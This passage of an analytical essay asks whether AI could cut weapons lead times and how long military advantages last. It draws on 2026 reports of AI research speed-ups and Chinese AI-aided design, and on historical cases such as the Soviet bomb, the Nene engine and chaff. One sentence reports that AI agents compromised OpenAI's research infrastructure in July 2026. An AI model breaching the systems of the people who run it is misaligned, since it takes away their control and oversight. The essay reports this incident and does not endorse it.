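Aschenbrenner thinks superhuman hacking might even give a country a decisive advantage before it has deployed its AI widely. There is now good evidence that AI can make discoveries in this area quickly. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards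 designed to resist quantum computers.

Replacing the older cryptography will take longer than finding its weaknesses did. Both companies know about the problem and have plenty of engineers, but they brought forward their own move to the newer standards only to the first half of 2027. Armed forces with thousands of older radios, satellites and weapons will probably need much longer.

There is a similar gap between finding and fixing ordinary software flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4 per cent of the total had a recorded fix. Some of the rest may have been recent or unimportant. Maintainers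 have to confirm each report, write a repair and check that it doesn't break anything else, and users then have to install it.

Rapid discovery of software flaws can also make the military threat seem greater than it is. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that attackers exploit only about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws. A digital weapon is also less dependable than a missile in storage, because the other side can make it useless with a single repair. Software is the clearest case in which AI could cut a lead time from years to weeks or days, but the advantage may not last.

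### How fast is AI research now?

AI companies are the best place to look for an early speed-up, because their research happens mostly on computers and their staff have the strongest models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August 2026, the company's AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in its research organisation. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

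New figures followed in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed without human help an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The rate also depended heavily on the kind of work, at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

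These success rates fit a speed-up much smaller than 100 times. If all research consisted of two-to-four-hour tasks, and agents finished 46 per cent of them instantly while people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1.9 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.54). In the weapons example, that would cut the research stage from 24 months to 13 and the whole programme from 72 months to 61. The true speed-up could be higher, because agents also help with tasks they can't finish alone, or lower, because people have to check the agents' work.

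OpenAI warned in September that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with its measures of agents' activity. As agents take over the easier tasks, the remaining ones fill more of the researchers' time, and computing power may become a tighter limit. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but the company had also acquired much more computing power. People still chose the priorities and judged the results. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that top researchers were using up to $23,000 of AI a day.

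Safety problems have also slowed OpenAI down. In July 2026 it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, so it shut down part of its training system and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. A defence ministry that used such agents to design weapons would have at least as much reason to stop and investigate.

Speed-ups in other sciences seem smaller. Scientists told Codreanu and colleagues how much time AI saved them, and in a 40-hour week those savings would make the scientists only about 1.2 times as fast. But AI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI doubled in seven months, so today's figures may be out of date well before a weapons programme that starts now finishes.

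### Has China already cut weapons development to months?

The research behind 2026 news reports on AI in Chinese weapons development is about much smaller tasks than the transformation those reports suggested was already under way. A widely read *South China Morning Post* story in May ran under a headline that AI was "massively increasing" the speed of development. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *AI is massively increasing China’s new weapon development speed* summarises the story and the study it was based on, which appeared in the Chinese defence engineering journal *Acta Armamentarii*.

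Researchers at Chongqing University built ChatBearing, an AI system that designs rolling bearings, the parts that let a shaft turn with little friction. It works out the loads, picks a bearing from a database of thousands and predicts how long it will last. The job used to take several hours and now takes less than three minutes. The researchers tried it on gearboxes for helicopter tail rotors and wind turbines, and on the drivetrains of electric cars.

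That is at least 60 times faster if the job used to take three hours, and bearings go into tanks, missiles and drones. But it saves only hours on each bearing. An engineer who designed a hundred of them one after another would save less than two months of full-time work, and the whole programme would finish that much sooner only if everyone else was waiting for the bearings. China's classified weapons networks are also cut off from the internet, and current language models mostly can't run inside them, so the country would first have to build separate AI systems for secret work.

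The Beijing institute for scientific intelligence claims that AI has made calculations about a thousand times more efficient and cut the time from a rocket engine's concept to a hardware test to two weeks (ITBear, *AI赋能科研新突破*, 2026). This would be a big improvement, and it includes building the hardware as well as designing it, but it covers only the first part of a lead time. The Jumo 004's design wasn't fit for mass production until three years and eight months after the engine's first run. A modern team with better models and sensors would probably need less time, but it would still have to find out how long the engine lasts.

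Engineers at the Chengdu institute behind China's J-20 stealth fighter published a warning in June 2026 that language models can invent data, according to MiGFlug's *The J-36’s Designers Have a Warning About AI* (2026). For example, a model asked for a foreign fighter's combat radius may give a precise figure that has no basis. If engineers shaped a stealth aircraft around invented figures for an enemy's radar, their flight tests might not reveal the mistake, because they would have no enemy radar to test the aircraft against.

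## Does the delay give rivals time to respond?

A long delay often gives rivals time to respond, but how much it helps them depends on how fast they can act. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after Hiroshima, and German night fighters recovered from a new radar countermeasure in about six weeks. By contrast, no country had matched American long-range precision strike two decades after the 1991 Gulf War. AI would lengthen a leader's advantage only if it sped up the leader more than its rivals.

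### How long does an advantage last?

An advantage begins when the leader fields a weapon at scale. It ends when a rival fields a copy at scale or finds a way to counter the weapon. Counting in months from the start of the leader's programme:

length of advantage = month the rival starts + months the rival needs − leader's lead time

Suppose the leader needs 72 months to field a missile at scale, and a rival notices the first test flights in month 36. If the rival then needs 60 months to field its own missile, it finishes in month 96, 24 months after the leader. If the rival instead chooses to jam the missile's guidance and can field jammers in 24 months, it is ready in month 60, 12 months before the leader has fielded its missile at scale.

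Now suppose AI cuts the leader's lead time to 26 months, with test flights in month 13. A rival without the AI still needs 60 months to make its own missile, so the leader's advantage grows from 24 months to 47. But if the rival has equally good AI and needs only 22 months, the advantage shrinks to 9 months.

Rivals have usually needed several years to adopt a new weapon. *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) records when each country first used 29 types of weapon, from flintlock muskets to armed drones. The quickest countries, mainly in Western Europe plus Russia and the United States, adopted them on average five to ten years after the first user. Countries adopted a weapon about two and a half years sooner if they fought a war in its first ten years, and about three years sooner if a neighbour adopted it in that time. These dates mark first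 use, and equipping a whole army took longer. Russia, for example, adopted a new rifle in 1891 and took five years to make two million of them.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

Soviet spies obtained the British MAUD report in October 1941, but the Soviet Union did not test its first atomic bomb until August 1949. Stanford historian David Holloway says in an Atomic Heritage Foundation interview (*David Holloway's Interview*, 2018) that the Soviet government did nothing with the report at first. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Stalin's police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected that the information was a trap. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942. He made the bomb a top priority only on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima.

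Espionage saved the Soviet scientists a lot of design work. Before they had any plutonium to test, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, told them about the impurity problem that had ruled out a gun-type plutonium bomb. He also described the implosion bomb in detail, and they copied it because Stalin wanted a bomb quickly. Holloway believes the stolen secrets saved "months or even years", according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995).

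Soviet physicists could probably have built a bomb without spies, though more slowly. In 1941 two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, calculated that a bomb would need only about 10 kg of uranium. They started from a paper that Rudolf Peierls had published openly in Britain.

Even with the stolen design, the Soviet project needed uranium, and in August 1945 the government did not know where it would get enough ore. A Soviet team had found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in Germany, which saved about a year on the first experimental reactor, and large deposits were found in East Germany in 1946. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or looking for uranium. Its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, had promised to deliver a bomb in 1947, but problems with plutonium production closed the first production reactor for a year.

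Stalin's crash programme took four years to reach its first test, while the Manhattan Project had taken about three from its official start. The war had devastated the Soviet Union, so this isn't a fair comparison between copying and inventing. But it shows that building a weapon from a working design can still take years when the materials are hard to make.

The United States spent most of its four-year atomic monopoly building up its arsenal. Its advantage outlasted the monopoly because even in 1953 the Soviet Union had no operational bomber force that could deliver atomic bombs to American cities.

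### A British engine in a Soviet fighter

The Soviet Union bought its first really good jet engine from Britain. It ordered Nene and Derwent engines from Rolls-Royce in spring 1946, when the British government needed money and Soviet timber. Hansard (1951), the record of Parliament, gives the total sold in 1947 as 25 Nenes and 30 Derwents.

Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, had warned that the Soviets might be producing copies of the Nene within three to five years. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*, they installed copies in the first MiG-15 fighters about 18 months after the first delivery and were producing whole squadrons six months later. By 1950 they were making more than 200 MiG-15s a month.

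Air & Space Magazine's *The Jet that Shocked the West* says Soviet designers put the British engines straight into prototypes instead of waiting for the copies, and the first prototype flew on the last day of 1947. They also used captured German research on swept wings. The early copies failed within hours, partly because of poor metal, but the Soviets improved them. In 1951 General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the US Air Force, told a secret Senate hearing that the Soviet version was better than any American jet engine.

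The United States had also started with a British engine, in 1941, but took about nine years to get jets into combat. It had less reason to hurry, and the engine it received was still experimental. By 1947 Rolls-Royce had solved many of the problems that had delayed the first jets, so the Soviets could skip much of that work. A rival that copies a mature weapon may therefore field it much faster than the leader did.

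Rolls-Royce had expected to stay "several steps ahead" of its customers, and it was already developing more powerful engines. Those engines didn't help the American crews in slower F-80 jets and B-29 bombers who met the MiG-15 over Korea in 1950. By November 1951 the MiGs had forced the B-29s to bomb only at night. The newer F-86 was a much closer match for the MiG, but American pilots were often outnumbered.

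### Countering a weapon without copying it

A rival can also end an advantage by finding a countermeasure, which may be much simpler than the weapon. Chaff, for example, is a cloud of metal strips that reflects radar waves, so that operators can't tell aircraft from false echoes. The strips work best at half the radar's wavelength. The British cut theirs to 27 cm, which suits a wavelength of about 54 cm.

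British researchers had a workable scheme for chaff in 1942, but the RAF did not use it until July 1943. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* explains that the British feared the Luftwaffe would copy it and use it against British radar. The Germans had also thought of chaff and held back for the same reason. According to a wartime timetable described in *Düppel considerations*, German experts met in January 1942 to discuss defences against it. Both countries delayed a weapon that was almost ready because using it once would reveal it to the enemy, who could easily copy it.

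By mid-1943 the RAF thought its new microwave radars could cope with German chaff, and it had far more bombers than Germany could send against Britain. On the first night of the Hamburg raids, it lost only 12 of 791 aircraft, or 1.5 per cent. The raids killed more than 40,000 civilians.

The Luftwaffe responded with a tactic called Wild Boar, in which fighter pilots flew over the burning city and looked for bombers by the light of the fires and searchlights. The Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After* quotes one radar operator as recalling, "Radar had nothing to do with our success that night." On 31 August, less than six weeks after chaff's first use, the RAF lost 7.6 per cent of the bombers it sent to Berlin. Three nights later it lost 6.3 per cent, still too many for a sustained campaign.

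Some of this increase came from the longer flight to Berlin and the city's stronger defences, so the losses overstate the German recovery. Chaff also still interfered with radar. But the Luftwaffe had restored much of its defence in weeks because it could use aircraft and searchlights it already had. It dropped its own chaff that October, though it had too few bombers for this to matter much.

### Why did precision strike spread so slowly?

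After the Gulf War, many American analysts expected other countries to copy long-range precision strike quickly. Watts (2013), in *The Evolution of Precision Strike*, found that it was still almost an American monopoly. He counts an attack as long-range if it needs a battle network that works almost in real time, regardless of how far the weapon flies. Killing a moving Taliban commander with a drone controlled from Nevada is therefore long-range even if the drone is close to him, while bombing a telephone exchange at a known address is short-range.

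Watts gives two main reasons for the slow spread. First, other countries did not need the capability enough to pay for it. Britain and France had the technical ability but did not invest, and Russia was short of money after the Cold War. The United States, by contrast, had commitments around the world and spent years hunting insurgent leaders. Second, it is hard to make sensors, communications, commanders and weapons work together fast enough. Even American forces had almost no success against Iraq's mobile missile launchers in 1991, including launchers that nearby aircrews had just seen firing.

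Lack of need is a good explanation for Britain and France, which could also rely on an American ally, but a weaker one for China, which had a strong reason to threaten American ships and bases near Taiwan. Watts thought China still faced formidable barriers in 2013, so the difficulty of building a network explains its case better. Soviet theorists had described such networks in detail by the early 1980s, but the Soviet Union was up to a decade behind in the computers needed to build them.

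Cost also mattered. Watts's *Precision Strike*, an article in The National Interest, says a long-range version of the JASSM cruise missile cost more than fifty times as much as a JDAM bomb.

Guided bombs themselves spread more widely. In *Who Gets Smart?*, Horowitz and Kahn (2022) studied which countries acquired them between 1960 and 2017. Countries facing threats at home or abroad were more likely to acquire them, and wealth seemed fundamental. The effect of threats also depended on a country's type of government and its willingness to ratify treaties on the laws of war. These results support Watts's emphasis on need and money, but they offer little evidence about networks. The Economist's *Smart bombs have gone global* (2021) notes that the study excluded even guided missiles.

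Other short-range weapons were cheap enough for many countries to buy. Watts describes an American guidance kit for artillery shells with a target price under $3,000. At a range of 30 km, half of all unguided shells land within 260 metres of the target, and the kit was meant to cut this to 30 metres. He expected such weapons to spread quickly. *Stealth and Scale* (Horowitz and Schwartz, 2024) reports that weak powers now have much better access to precise weapons. Armed drones spread in a similar way. By 2017 more than 30 countries had or were developing them, according to CNAS's *Drone Proliferation* (2017).

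### Could a rival keep up with AI-driven research?

If the leader's research keeps accelerating, rivals may spend their time copying weapons that are obsolete by the time the copies are ready. Suppose a rival needs three years to copy a fighter. If the leader fields a new generation every six years, the copy is up to date for three years. If the leader fields one every year, the copy is three generations behind when it enters service. The leader gains this advantage only if it fields the new fighters, because until then its pilots are still flying the old ones.

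An obsolete copy can also be good enough. The first Soviet atomic bomb copied a four-year-old design when the United States already had a better design, but it could still have destroyed a city. Falling behind would matter more for fighters, whose pilots have to beat newer aircraft.

If industrial capacity determines how fast weapons are fielded, a rival with more of it could field a weapon first. Suppose a country gets superhuman AI two years before its rival, a lead that Aschenbrenner thinks could be decisive. Its AI designs a missile almost immediately, but testing, production and training take another 48 months. If the rival gets equally good AI in month 24 and needs only 20 months for the same work, it finishes in month 44, four months before the leader.

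In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and William MacAskill consider whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to human-level AI but still win the race to expand industry. They also argue that twice a rival's economic output could bring 30 years of technological advantage. That seems too simple as a rule for weapons. An economy growing by 2.3 per cent a year takes about 30 years to double, but a country that doubles its output by building more of the same factories doesn't get the inventions of those 30 years. It would still have to spend the extra output on developing and testing better weapons.

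Theft could close a gap in AI faster than it closed the gap in atomic weapons. A spy who copied a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would have the model itself, not just instructions for building one. The rival would still need enough computers to run it and factories to make any weapons designed with it.

### Would a rival attack before the weapon is ready?

A rival that sees a dangerous weapon coming might try to stop it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes this argument about a race to build superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. Supporters of such a race usually assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. If a nuclear-armed rival believed this too, it would expect to lose its ability to deter an attack. It might then use, or threaten to use, cyberattacks or conventional weapons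 against data centres and chip factories while its deterrent still worked.

The leader could avoid this danger if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, could not see how far the project had got, or expected to win the race themselves. Katzke and Futerman think secrecy is unlikely to work, because rivals could watch energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Rivals can also steal the research and keep up if security is weak, but strong security gives them more reason to attack.

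New weapons would give rivals further warning, since factories, test flights and training exercises are hard to hide. A slow build-up gives a rival more time to attack but also less reason to, because the rival has a better chance of keeping up. The danger of an attack is probably greatest when a rival expects the other side to gain a sudden, decisive advantage and has enough warning to prevent it.

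The early atomic age offers only limited evidence. Stalin knew about the Manhattan Project but did not attack it, though he had little means of doing so. After Hiroshima, he built his own bomb and refused to make concessions under pressure. Near the end of the war, the United States did act against possible Soviet uranium supplies. Groves had a uranium plant north of Berlin bombed, and American troops removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from the future Soviet zone of Germany. But these operations took place on enemy territory during a war. Bombing a plant inside the Soviet Union would have risked a new war, and the United States did not do it even while it alone had the bomb.
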